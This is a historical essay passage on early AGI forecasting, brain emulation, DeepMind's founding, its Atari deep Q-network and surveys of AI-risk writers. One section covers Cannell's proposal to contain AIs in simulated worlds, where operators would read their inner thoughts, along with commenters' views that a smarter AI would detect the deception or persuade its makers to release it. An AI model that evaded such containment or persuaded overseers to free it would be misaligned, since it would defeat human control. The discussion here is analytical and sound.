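Legg's figure of 10¹⁶ assumed the same number of connections as Kurzweil's and half the rate. Both men treated the connection between neurons as the smallest part that matters, and the estimate changes enormously if it isn't. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) listed Kurzweil's figure among estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second. The lowest was scaled up from the retina, and the highest assumes that protein tubes inside the cells do the computing. They estimated that supercomputer power per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years.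 At that rate, going from the lowest estimate to the highest would take about 59 years.

According to an attendee's notes, *THE SINGULARITY SUMMIT 2010 (day 1)* (2010), Kurzweil told the Summit by video link in August 2010 that a full simulation of the brain was two decades away, and that computers would by then be millions of times more powerful than a brain. If the notes are accurate, the second prediction was higher than the trend implied. Tenfold growth every 3.7 years would take the fastest computers to about 10²¹ operations a second by 2030, 50,000 times Kurzweil's own figure for the brain.

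### The emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom, colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 that brought together experts on neuroscience, scanning and computing. Sandberg presented it at the 2009 Summit, where an attendee took the notes posted as *Singularity Summit* (Jata, 2009). The plan has four stages:

1. Technicians preserve a brain and cut it into very thin slices.
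2. Microscopes photograph every slice in enough detail to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 millionths of a millimetre across.
3. Software traces each fibre from slice to slice, finds the connections, and estimates from their appearance how the cells and connections behave.
4. A computer runs the resulting model, attached to a simulated body in simulated surroundings.

Emulating a brain requires little theory of learning, just as a program can run an old console's games without anyone knowing how the games work. The program copies how the console's chip changes its memory at each step, which is enough to run the game. For a brain, the equivalent is a database of the parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. If the brain learns by temporal-difference errors, a correct copy will too, even if its makers have never heard of them. Sandberg and Bostrom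 thought that researchers could come to know every component of the brain without any insight into how the components produce intelligence.

But researchers do need a theory of the parts, which a wiring diagram does not provide. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists had mapped its whole nervous system by 1986. In 2008 they still lacked detailed electrical measurements of the cells, probably because such small neurons are hard to study. Nobody knew how much a microscope image would reveal about a cell's behaviour.

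The plan also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, meaning that below some level the fine detail stops mattering. For example, a computer emulator can ignore slight variations in the currents in the computer's chips, because its logic depends only on ones and zeros. Turbulent water has no such level, because tiny eddies affect large ones, and a model that leaves them out goes wrong. If the brain is like turbulent water in this way, emulation won't work at any practical level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom presented this as an open scientific question and suggested testing it by emulating small pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail and comparing the results. They also proposed training a snail or an insect before scanning it, to check whether the copy remembered the training.

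### What each level would cost

They distinguished 11 levels of detail. A more abstract model needs less computing power but more understanding of the brain. For six of the levels, the table gives the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time, first on the price trend for ordinary computers and then on the trend for supercomputers.

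| Level | What the model tracks | Operations a second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each cell | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals within each cell | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
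| 8 | The states of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more hopeful about abstract models, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9.

The supercomputer dates look too early. The column starts with 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, the speed of Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that Sandberg and Bostrom themselves say cost about $100 million. Their formula for performance per dollar puts level 4 at about 2026 for a budget of $1 million. The inputs for that level (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each, 1,000 steps a second) also multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than 10¹⁸, which would move the date to about 2030. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that all these figures were rough, but the slips matter for anyone who took 2019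 as the year the hardware would be ready.

Sandberg and Bostrom's own conclusion was more cautious. They wrote that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On the slower trend, this would take a large project, with a budget of a billion dollars moving the date from 2068 to about 2049. These dates cover only the hardware. They found the technologies specific to emulation, such as processing huge numbers of tissue blocks, the hardest to forecast because few people worked on them.

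Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI in one respect, because its goal is well defined, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. Legg had no comparable list of milestones. On the other hand, an emulation project has little to show until most of the stages work. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results to be useful in AI, and other risk writers came to fear this.

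### Sejnowski and Bray at the 2010 Summit

On 14 August 2010, the Summit's first day ended with a debate titled "Will We Soon Realistically Emulate Biological Systems?", moderated by Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president. Hassabis, who rejected emulation as too slow, had spoken a few hours earlier.

Dennis Bray, a biologist at Cambridge, was sceptical. According to Baker, he spent half an hour on the workings and remaining mysteries of a single cell, then reminded the audience that the brain has 100 billion neurons whose connections are also poorly understood. He asked how anyone could model a machine on something people don't understand. Terrence Sejnowski, who ran a computational biology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, showed a simulation of one nerve cell releasing a chemical signal, set to the music from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He agreed that the complexity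 was daunting but expected growing computer power to overcome it. He said even an incomplete model would help, because researchers could learn from its failures which pieces were missing.

The two disagreed less than the format implied. According to the attendee's notes, they agreed that the cell is an amazing computer, and Bray's doubts were about copying living tissue, not about machine intelligence. In *Brain vs. Machine*, Bray (2011) wrote that there was "every reason to be optimistic" about machines performing the same mental functions as people. Bray and the roboticist Rodney Brooks later contributed to a forum in *Nature*, Bray under the heading "Brain emulation requires cells" and Brooks under "Avoid the cerebral blind alley".

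Sejnowski (2010), in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, argued mostly from the value of understanding the brain. He compared brain science to physics, where working out how nature behaves lets people build aeroplanes and radios. That argument supports Kurzweil's route or Hassabis's better than a cell-by-cell copy, which would not need the understanding. Baker drew the opposite lesson from aviation, because the first aviators studied birds but the machine that finally worked was not much like one. The history fits either view, because engineers used the principles of flight without copying feathers, and nobody in 2010 knew which features of the brain were the corresponding principles.

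### Cannell's proposal of 2010

Jacob Cannell, who wrote on LessWrong, was closer to Legg than Kurzweil or the emulation planners were. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, which he later dated to 2010, he assumed that a design "loosely" inspired by the brain was a reasonably efficient way to build AI, and that this would be possible in about 2020 to 2030. When another reader said he expected a circuit simulation of the brain, he denied it. He thought early strong AI would use many of the brain's principles without being an exact copy. He reasoned that if blind evolution found a circuit that thinks with a certain number of parts in a certain number of steps, engineers should eventually match it with about as many parts and steps, or fewer.

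The post was mainly about safety. Cannell wanted to raise a community of AIs inside a simulated world, where they would believe they were human and have no reason to look for a way out. The operators could pause the world, rewind it and listen to each mind's inner speech. He considered several kinds of world, including one with no sign of a creator and one in which a fake god issued moral commands. He also suggested altering the simulated science so that the inhabitants would take longer to invent AI. He expected many separate minds rather than one giant one, because signals take longer to cross a larger machine. He argued that human, elephant and whale brains had all stopped growing at around the same size, probably because a bigger brain loses more in speed than it gains in memory.

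Cannell's proposal got a cool reception. One commenter called it one of the naive security measures that "fail spectacularly" against an AI smarter than people, and asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could keep up such a deception against a brilliant adult. Another expected the AI to persuade its makers to release it. Cannell answered that an AI would have to know it had makers before it could persuade them. A third objected that he was proposing to put a whole civilisation in a jar for economic gain, and Cannell admitted that he hadn't considered the moral side.

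### The universal learning hypothesis of 2015

In 2010 Cannell took brain-like AI as a starting assumption. He did not argue for it at length until June 2015, in a LessWrong essay published nearly three years after deep learning's success in the ImageNet contest. The essay argued that the brain is a universal learning machine. On this view, people are born with a learning system, a reward system, a rough brain layout and a few simple circuits, and they learn every important mental skill.

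He contrasted this with evolved modularity, the theory of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that the mind consists largely of inborn mechanisms specialised for particular tasks. Their work had shaped the community's picture of the mind, and Yudkowsky had placed his 2002 account of general intelligence within their framework.

Cannell's evidence began with the rewired ferrets that Legg had cited in his thesis. He added that the animals' hearing region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex and let them see, though less well than normal. Some blind people learn to find objects by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and a 2011 scanning study found that they process the echoes largely in visual cortex. The genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one, and the first visual area alone has about 200 million neurons, so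 that area probably consists of a simple pattern repeated many times. Finally, deep learning had started to outperform other methods on vision, speech and Atari games using simple general methods, and some of the networks had developed internal features like those in the cortex.

A general-purpose cortex still needs something to direct it. Cannell proposed that the basal ganglia, which learn from dopamine, do this by switching connections between cortical regions on and off and learning from reward which settings work. With 100 regions, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible connections to control. His proposal resembles Legg's 2009 sketch of a general learner on top of a reward system.

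### Objections to the hypothesis

The main critic in the comments pointed out that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and even across species, and that damage to one region can cause a specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces, that never fully heals. Cannell replied that location could explain the pattern, since the visual area is where signals from the eyes arrive, and that damage to a trained region destroys what it has learned, even if it could have learned something else. The critic also suggested that the ferrets might have been routing signals to their intact visual areas. Cannell had a good answer to this, because the experimenters had recorded directly from the rewired region. He had less to say about why many newborn mammals can already do complicated things.

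Part of the disagreement arises because "one algorithm" can mean several things. In an email exchange that Open Philanthropy published, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone distinguished a common learning rule, by which data shapes the circuits the same way everywhere, from a common computation, in which every area processes its input the same way. He also thought it possible that areas share only a way of communicating and are otherwise quite specialised. The ferret result is decent evidence for a common learning rule and weaker evidence for a common computation. Someone building AI mainly needs the learning rule, and knowing that one exists does not reveal what it is.

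Specialisation and a single algorithm may also be compatible. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, a 2012 conference paper, argued with some qualifications that the mind is usefully described as a set of fairly independent units and that the whole cortex runs one algorithm. It also argued that a design that works at larger sizes can explain the mental differences between people and other primates. Cannell presented the first two ideas as rivals, which made the case for learning seem to depend more on disproving modularity than it did.

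Cannell also thought AGI "could be surprisingly close". A single graphics card of 2015 could run a network with about 10 billion connections, and the brain has about 100 trillion, so by that crude count 10,000 cards would match the brain. Like Kurzweil's and Legg's estimates, this covered only the computing power needed to run one finished mind. One reader asked how much more researchers would need for trial and error to find a working design, perhaps 10 or 100 times as much.

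### Raising a machine

If people learn almost everything that makes up a mind, a machine's character will depend mostly on its training. Cannell claimed, without showing how he got the figure, that 99.999 per cent of the adult human mind is learned, and inferred that an AI raised on human data would turn out fairly human. He therefore returned to his simulated worlds. New designs would start in worlds without computers, and those that behaved well would move to more advanced worlds and eventually to the real one. He granted that this left the problem of values unsolved, and suggested studying how people acquire theirs.

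This is a more detailed version of Hibbard's idea that a machine could learn to care about people as a child does. It has the same weakness, because a child's upbringing acts on an inborn reward system, which Cannell himself described as fairly complicated.

Cannell's readers also doubted that the deception would last. One pointed out that people already wonder whether they live in a simulation, without anyone outside telling them. Another asked how anyone could tell from a neural network's logs whether it had guessed that it was in a simulation. Cannell's plan depended on software that could turn a network's activity into readable thoughts, and in 2015 nobody knew how to build it.

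## What DeepMind's founders took from neuroscience, 2010 to 2014

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, the same year Cannell proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds. Within three years the company was training learning programs in much simpler simulated worlds, old video games.

Hassabis presented his approach that August at the Singularity Summit. According to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, which reprints the opening of a magazine feature, he told the audience he would talk about approaches to building AGI, but hesitated before saying the term. Most AGI researchers Legg knew kept it out of their papers, which makes Hassabis's hesitation easy to understand.

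### The brain's algorithms in a different form

Two days before the talk, the Kurzweil Library published an interview with Hassabis. He said he had decided in 2005 to move from the narrow AI in his games to AGI, and had taken a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted to take the brain's algorithms rather than its wiring and rewrite them to suit silicon. He thought whole-brain emulation was at least 50 years from producing AGI. The algorithms he thought worth finding were those for problems that AGI must also solve, such as how to acquire knowledge and how to get from a perception to a concept. He and his colleagues at University College London were looking for them using methods from brain scans to recordings of single cells.

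His example of a brain-inspired algorithm was HMAX, Poggio's model of vision, which alternates two kinds of layer. In the first, each unit responds to one pattern in one place, such as an upright edge near the top left. In the second, each unit takes the strongest signal from a group of neighbouring units that respond to the same pattern, so it can detect an upright edge anywhere in that area. After a few rounds, the top units respond to complicated shapes almost wherever they appear. Poggio's group based this arrangement on what neuroscientists knew about cells in the visual cortex, but the program uses ordinary arithmetic and doesn't simulate the brain's chemistry. It also doesn't form concepts, so it could pick out a car in a photograph without representing the fact that cars are heavy.

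Hassabis and Legg both thought the brain was a good guide to designing AGI, but they expected the hardest part, an algorithm for concepts, to come from different fields. Hassabis's plan depended on neuroscientists finding the algorithm, while Legg expected machine learning researchers to develop a substitute first.

### Memory and imagination

Hassabis's own research was on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to remember events. He took it up after a failure in the games business. His studio, Elixir, had promised a political simulation with about a million citizens, each with their own beliefs and routines. The game it released in August 2003 covered one city, with ten factions instead of thousands, and Elixir closed in April 2005. These details come from tianpan.co (2026), a blog that summarises *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis,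 published in March 2026. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, which covers the same biography, programming game characters had convinced Hassabis that orderly rules could not lead to powerful AI.

For his doctorate, Demis Hassabis worked with Eleanor Maguire, a memory specialist. In 2007 they and two colleagues reported an experiment on a small group of patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus. The researchers asked each patient to describe a scene from a short prompt, such as lying on a white beach in a tropical bay. Healthy volunteers described a place with things arranged around them, but most of the patients gave scattered details that did not form a single scene. Doctors already knew that such patients had trouble recalling their past, and the experiment showed that they also had trouble imagining events that had never happened. *Science* listed the finding among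 the ten breakthroughs of the year.

A machine designer could take two ideas from this. One is to keep a record of particular events, separate from the skills the machine learns from them. The other is to recombine pieces of that record into possible futures and choose an action by comparing their outcomes. Choosing this way is close to the "model-based" method that Daw, Niv and Dayan had attributed to the brain two years earlier.

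According to tianpan.co, Hassabis treated the result of the hippocampus experiment as a design principle and concluded that a machine that only recognises patterns can't be truly general. His 2010 interview doesn't mention the hippocampus, though, so it is hard to tell how much the principle guided him at the time. The experiment also showed what the hippocampus is needed for, but not how it works. In Marr's terms, it was about the problem the brain solves, whereas Hassabis had said he was looking for the algorithm.

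### What Legg and Suleyman added

Legg and Hassabis met in 2009 at the Gatsby Unit. Legg was enthusiastic about the brain too. According to the abstract of his March 2010 Oxford seminar, on the Oxford Martin School's site, he planned to argue that the brain's architecture provides "useful design insights" for AGI. But most of what he added to Hassabis's plan came from outside neuroscience.

Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which scores one agent across many environments, gave DeepMind a way to think about generality. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in ways that increase a score, so any task with a score could serve as an environment. Hassabis could draw on neuroscience for the agent's components, such as a memory for events or a way to form concepts. Legg also worried that badly built AI might cause human extinction, and he later led DeepMind's research on AGI safety.

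Suleyman had no technical training. He was a close friend of Hassabis's younger brother. He had left Oxford at 19 and helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and later worked as a human rights policy officer for the Mayor of London. He knew how institutions worked and how to negotiate with them, which became important when the company ran short of money.

Hassabis told an audience at Stanford in June 2026 that DeepMind's business plan was to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. McDowell (2026), who introduced the published transcript, called the plan "almost comically audacious". Hassabis remembered that it had confused the few venture capitalists in Britain.

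### The first money

DeepMind found its first investor through the risk community, though accounts differ on how. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped to fund the Summit. According to LittleSis, a database about powerful people, Thiel first met Hassabis there. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, places their conversation at a party at Thiel's home. The summary on tianpan.co says Thiel hosted the Summit at his mansion, but the Summit met in a conference hall. On millicosm's reading of the biography, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The other accounts are consistent if the introduction came through the Summit and the pitch took place at the party.

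Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, and he told the *Times* that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He talked about chess instead of his business, explaining that the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested.

Business Insider gives the sum as about $2.25 million, and tianpan.co gives it as £1.4 million. These figures agree, since a pound was worth roughly $1.55 to $1.60 in the second half of 2010, making £1.4 million about $2.2 million. Tianpan.co's conversion to $1.85 million is wrong. Hassabis remembered "a couple of million dollars".

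Thiel's reasons for investing in 2010 had less to do with safety. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, he was comfortable investing partly because AGI was such a contrarian bet.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearer case of an investor from the risk community. According to Semafor, he was sceptical about the danger until he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. Semafor also calls him an early backer and board member of DeepMind. But according to a correction in the LessWrong thread *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, written in the first person as Tallinn, his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

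Thiel's first investment was less than 5 per cent of the more than $50 million DeepMind had raised by the time of its sale. But it was more important than its size suggests, because when he made it the founders were taking no salary and had no other funding.

### Games as a training ground

Hassabis gave several reasons for starting with games. They are self-contained, and their designers made them to challenge people. A program can play them thousands of times without doing any harm, and the score measures exactly how well it is doing, which suits reinforcement learning. At the time, researchers mostly tested reinforcement learning on toy problems such as the 7-by-10 grid in Legg's thesis, and nobody knew whether it would work on anything large.

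Legg also had reason to use games, since his 2011 test for whether AGI was getting close included learning many of them from raw input. The software DeepMind used to run its Atari games came from researchers at the University of Alberta, who had built it to test general agents. One of them, Joel Veness, had worked with Legg on the practical version of his intelligence measure. A large set of arcade games is a crude sample of the "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and people can compare an agent's scores with their own.

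DeepMind began with Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth and the first to 21 points wins. The opponent was a routine built into the game with direct access to the ball's position, while DeepMind's program had only the picture on the screen. Hassabis remembered the program jerking its bat around and losing every game 21–0 for what felt like six months and may have been two. He wondered whether the company was 10 or 20 years too early, and its money was running out. Then the program won a point, which might have been luck, and after that it began to win games.

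### How the Atari system learned

Volodymyr Mnih, Koray Kavukcuoglu, David Silver and colleagues described the finished system in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented at a workshop in December 2013. They called the method a deep Q-network. It works as follows:

1. The program shrinks each screen image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four images, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. This gives 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers.
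2. Those numbers go into a neural network. Its first two layers scan the images for small patterns, and the next layer combines what they find. The output layer has one number for each joystick action, an estimate of the total future reward if the player takes that action now. This estimate is called Q.
3. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q. Sometimes it acts at random, so that it keeps finding out about moves it would not otherwise try. It starts with entirely random play and reduces this to one action in ten.
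4. It stores what happened as a memory with four parts: the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. The reward is +1 if the score went up, −1 if it went down and 0 otherwise. The program keeps the most recent million memories.
5. It draws 32 memories at random from the store.
6. For each of them it works out a temporal-difference error.
7. Backpropagation adjusts the network's connections to make those errors smaller, and the program returns to step 1 with the next image.

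The error in step 6 is a version of the formula that seems to describe dopamine:

error = r + γ · max Q(next situation) − Q(situation, action taken)

In Breakout, the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks. Suppose the ball is falling towards the right. The network gives "left" a value of 0.2, "stay" 0.5 and "right" 0.6, so the program moves right. No brick breaks, so the reward r is 0. In the next situation the network's highest value is 0.9. With γ at 0.99, the better-informed estimate is 0 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89, and the error is 0.89 − 0.6 = 0.29. Training therefore raises the network's value for "right" in positions like this one. When a brick does break a second or so later, training gradually passes the value of that reward back to the moves that made it possible, as the value of the juice passed back to the tone.

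The random draw in step 5, called experience replay, solved a problem that had discouraged many researchers from using this combination. Neural networks learn best from varied examples, but successive moments in a game are nearly identical. If the program rates left as the best move, the ball and bat spend more time on the left, so the network trains mostly on that side of the screen and can lose what it learned about the other. Mixing older moments with recent ones breaks this pattern. It also lets the program learn from each moment many times.

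Replay determined which kind of temporal-difference learning the Atari team used. An old memory may come from an earlier version of the network that played much worse, and Sarsa would learn from the move that version made next. Q-learning uses the best next move the current network can find, so old memories stay useful. In 2009 Legg was waiting to find out which version of temporal-difference learning the brain uses, but the team chose Q-learning for this engineering reason.

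DeepMind added a frozen copy of the network to the larger version of the system that it published in *Nature* in 2015. The copy supplies the estimates for the next situation, so that the target doesn't move each time the network changes. The summary on tianpan.co mistakenly credits the 2013 system with this device. DeepMind also tested how much replay and the frozen copy each contributed. In Breakout, the 2015 system scored about 317 points with both, 241 without the frozen copy, 10 without replay and 3 with neither.

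The 2013 system used the same network design and settings for all seven games it played, but the team trained a new copy from scratch for each. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. In Breakout it averaged 168 points to the expert's 31. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it averaged about 1,700 to the expert's 28,000. The team said the system fell short in games like Seaquest because they require a strategy that extends over a long time.

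The program used the same learning method for each game, but nothing it learned in one game carried over to the next. A network that had mastered Breakout had to start Pong from nothing, so the system didn't pass the part of Legg's test that required applying lessons from one game to another. Some accounts overstate the result. Millicosm says the program mastered the entire suite of Atari games in December 2013, when it had played seven, and Tianpan.co describes a general intelligence that carries its capacity across domains.

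### Which parts came from the brain

| Part of the system | Source in machine learning | Connection with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference error | Sutton (1988); Q-learning, by Chris Watkins (1989) | Grew partly out of animal psychology; dopamine matches it |
| Layers that scan the picture | Convolutional networks, from the 1980s | Early designs copied findings about the visual cortex |
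| Adjusting the connections | Backpropagation | No agreed equivalent |
| Experience replay | Long-Ji Lin, early 1990s | Resembles replay in the hippocampus |
| Random moves and simplified rewards | Ordinary engineering | None that mattered to the design |

The system's main methods had all been available in machine learning for about 20 years. It was new in making them work together, with graphics cards fast enough to train the network. Its builders were machine-learning specialists. Mnih had studied reinforcement learning in Alberta and neural networks under Hinton in Toronto. Silver, an old friend of Hassabis who had worked at Elixir, had earned his doctorate in Alberta, where Sutton was based. Kavukcuoglu knew how to design the networks.

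Replay is the idea that most plausibly came from Hassabis's field. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus quickly stores individual events and plays them back to the cortex, which learns slowly from the mixture. They argued that without this mixing, new learning would overwrite the old. The Atari team faced nearly the same problem. Hibbard had a similar but looser idea in 2002, when he guessed that people work out which action earned a reward by running through events in their minds.

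DeepMind's 2013 Atari paper credited experience replay to Lin's work on learning programs and justified it on practical grounds. The 2015 version called it biologically inspired. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review by Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick, described replay in the Atari system as directly inspired by theories of how the brain's memory systems interact. Both origins may be real, since the team could have learned the technique from an engineering paper while Hassabis recognised it from the hippocampus. The written record from 2013 supports only the engineering origin. If neuroscience did inspire replay, it contributed the most valuable part of the system, judging by the Breakout test.

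The Atari program did not use the finding about imagination that made Hassabis's name in neuroscience. It estimated a value for each action and took the highest, like the "model-free" system in Daw, Niv and Dayan's account, and had no model of the game to plan with. It also did not get from perception to concepts in the sense Hassabis meant in 2010. Its layers learned whatever patterns helped to predict reward, by a method that did not come from a neuroscience experiment. Legg's guess that machine learning would supply the equivalent of the cortex held up better here than Hassabis's hope of finding the algorithm in the brain.

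### The sale to Google

DeepMind grew to about 50 researchers by 2013 and had nothing to sell. It tried to raise $65 million with Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, as the lead investor, but Luke Nosek, a partner there and a DeepMind board member, called to say his colleagues no longer wanted to lead. According to *Book review*, Thiel lost interest in late 2012 because of the cost and because he felt AI had become too mainstream. The crisis peaked in late 2013, according to tianpan.co. Suleyman turned to Solina Chau, who invested for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and she put in $13.6 million. Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million.

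Google's interest seems to have begun when Elon Musk, who held a small stake in DeepMind, boasted about it to Google co-founder Larry Page. At Musk's birthday party in autumn 2013, Page told Hassabis that building enough computing infrastructure for AGI would take most of a career and that Google already had it. That conversation came before the Atari presentation in December, so the presentation cannot have started the talks, though tianpan.co implies elsewhere that it did.

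Facebook also made an offer, with a lower price per share but large bonuses for the founders, which may be why Hassabis remembers it as the larger offer. He turned it down after a dinner at which Mark Zuckerberg seemed as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI. Musk tried to put together his own bid but failed.

Google's negotiator proposed paying about $10 million for each of 30 to 40 core researchers, or $300 million to $400 million. The founders held out for nearly twice as much. Google announced the purchase on 26 January 2014, and reports at the time put the price at $650 million, a figure that AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) repeats. Tianpan.co lists three conditions that Google accepted:

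- an independent ethics and safety board with authority over how all of Google used DeepMind's technology
- a ban on military uses
- DeepMind's independence in London, with control of its own research

The board met once, and Google never disclosed who sat on it. Millicosm and *Book review* both describe an oversight meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, and Hassabis felt they used what they heard there against him when they backed OpenAI, the rival laboratory Musk helped found in December 2015. Google's general AI principles later replaced the board and allowed potentially harmful uses if the benefits outweighed the harms. By 2024 DeepMind researchers were circulating an open letter against the company's military contracts, which they saw as breaking the 2014 terms.

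Hassabis has since said that safety is not about governance structures, and that a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". That may be true of boards in general, but this one met only once, so it hardly had a chance to fail in a crisis. Its history shows that a promise of oversight is worth little when the buyer controls whether the overseers meet.

### The risk community, neuroscience or neither

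The risk community clearly helped DeepMind to get started. The Summit gave Hassabis a platform and a way to reach Thiel, and Tallinn's later investment followed from his conversation with Yudkowsky. The community's influence on what the company did with the money is less clear. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", although he shared the assumption, common in that community, that AI would be safest if a single group built it first. He imagined a secluded team of elite scientists, similar to the Manhattan Project. Legg, who had been involved in the community since its early days, was the main link between it and DeepMind.

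The safety conditions had mixed origins. Legg had the strongest views on extinction, but Suleyman pushed Google hardest for the board, and his concerns came from public policy and human rights. The conditions dealt with who would control the technology and how they could use it, but did not address how to give a machine good goals, the question that had occupied Yudkowsky and Hibbard.

Several other choices came from neither source. Hassabis used games because he had spent his first career making them, and he kept DeepMind in London to draw on European researchers and avoid investors who wanted quarterly results. He sold the company because he could not raise enough money for the computing power AGI needed.

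Neuroscience gave DeepMind its public identity. Stanford HAI's profile *Demis Hassabis* calls it "a neuroscience-inspired AI company", and Microsoft Research's *Symposium* (2016) still listed a talk on how systems neuroscience could help the quest for AGI. Hassabis described the contribution more modestly in 2026, as "inspiration for algorithmic ideas". The 2017 review described two uses for neuroscience: suggesting new algorithms and providing evidence that existing ones are worth pursuing. The second use describes the early company better. The dopamine results gave Legg an answer to people who saw no connection between reinforcement learning and AGI, and he and Hassabis built a company around the method when it had barely worked outside toy problems.

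## Why most AI-risk writers did not share the bet

Hassabis and Legg staked a company on learning systems. Most people who wrote about AI risk in those years did not expect AGI to come that way, and many of them thought nobody should be building it yet. Now that neural networks have succeeded, it is easier to think of reasons for these views than to find out which reasons people gave at the time.

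### How small the minority was

The nearest thing to a count comes from polls at two conferences whose audiences overlapped with the risk writers.

At the AGI conference in Washington in March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people, 11 of them academics. All but four were doing AI research. One question listed approaches, including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary methods, a big store of knowledge entered by hand, and an "integrative design" that combined several approaches. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported that none of the specific approaches had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory did best. There was strong agreement that combining approaches was better.

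AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a later summary, notes that people at such a conference were probably unusually optimistic about dates. Goertzel also had a stake in the answer, since he had founded the conference series and OpenCog was an integrative design. The survey's list of approaches also doesn't distinguish Legg's view from Goertzel's. Legg wanted to combine approaches by joining a substitute for the cortex to a reinforcement learner, and deep belief networks fit under both neural networks and probability theory.

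Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports the views of participants at the Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. The survey collected 35 forms, from about 41 per cent of participants. One question was how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, eight chose whole-brain emulation, 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology", and 12 chose a completely artificial design, related to the brain as planes are to birds. Chance could easily produce these differences, since an even split would give each option about 11. Answers did not differ significantly between philosophers, AI researchers and the other professional groups, but with so few answers, only a large difference would have been detectable.

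At that conference, then, it was an ordinary opinion that AGI would borrow from the brain. Legg's date was much less ordinary.

| Forecast | 10 per cent by | 50 per cent by | 90 per cent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 interview, human-level AI | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| 2009 AGI conference, median answers, AI that passes a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2011 Future of Humanity Institute conference, median answers, human-level AI | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

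Legg was 90 per cent sure that human-level AI would arrive by 2050. The typical respondent at the 2011 conference thought it as likely as not by then, and the earliest year anyone there gave for an even chance was 2030. The 2009 figures are a looser comparison because they concern a different achievement, holding a conversation well enough to pass as a person.

Bostrom and Vincent Müller later polled a wider group. According to PT-AI, the site of a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, 170 of the 549 people they approached responded. Respondents could choose any number of approaches from a list of those that might contribute most to human-level AI. Algorithms from computational neuroscience were chosen by 42.0 per cent, artificial neural networks by 39.6 per cent and logic-based systems by 21.3 per cent. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on the poll,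 reports that the first group received the questions in November 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had just won the ImageNet contest, so the answers may already reflect that result.

The groups disagreed sharply about emulation, so a person's idea of the mainstream depended a lot on which conference they went to. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, 46 per cent of those from AGI conferences chose emulation and none of the most-cited AI researchers did.

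None of these polls counted the people who expected AGI to come soon from a learning system and feared it. Legg said he knew very few people who even studied the relevant subjects in combination.

### The poor record of neural networks

By 2010, neural networks had done little that looked like general intelligence, and even the optimists admitted that an important part was missing. Legg thought a substitute for the cortex might take ten years, and Hassabis was still looking for an algorithm that could form concepts. This is a good explanation for the mood among AI researchers in general.

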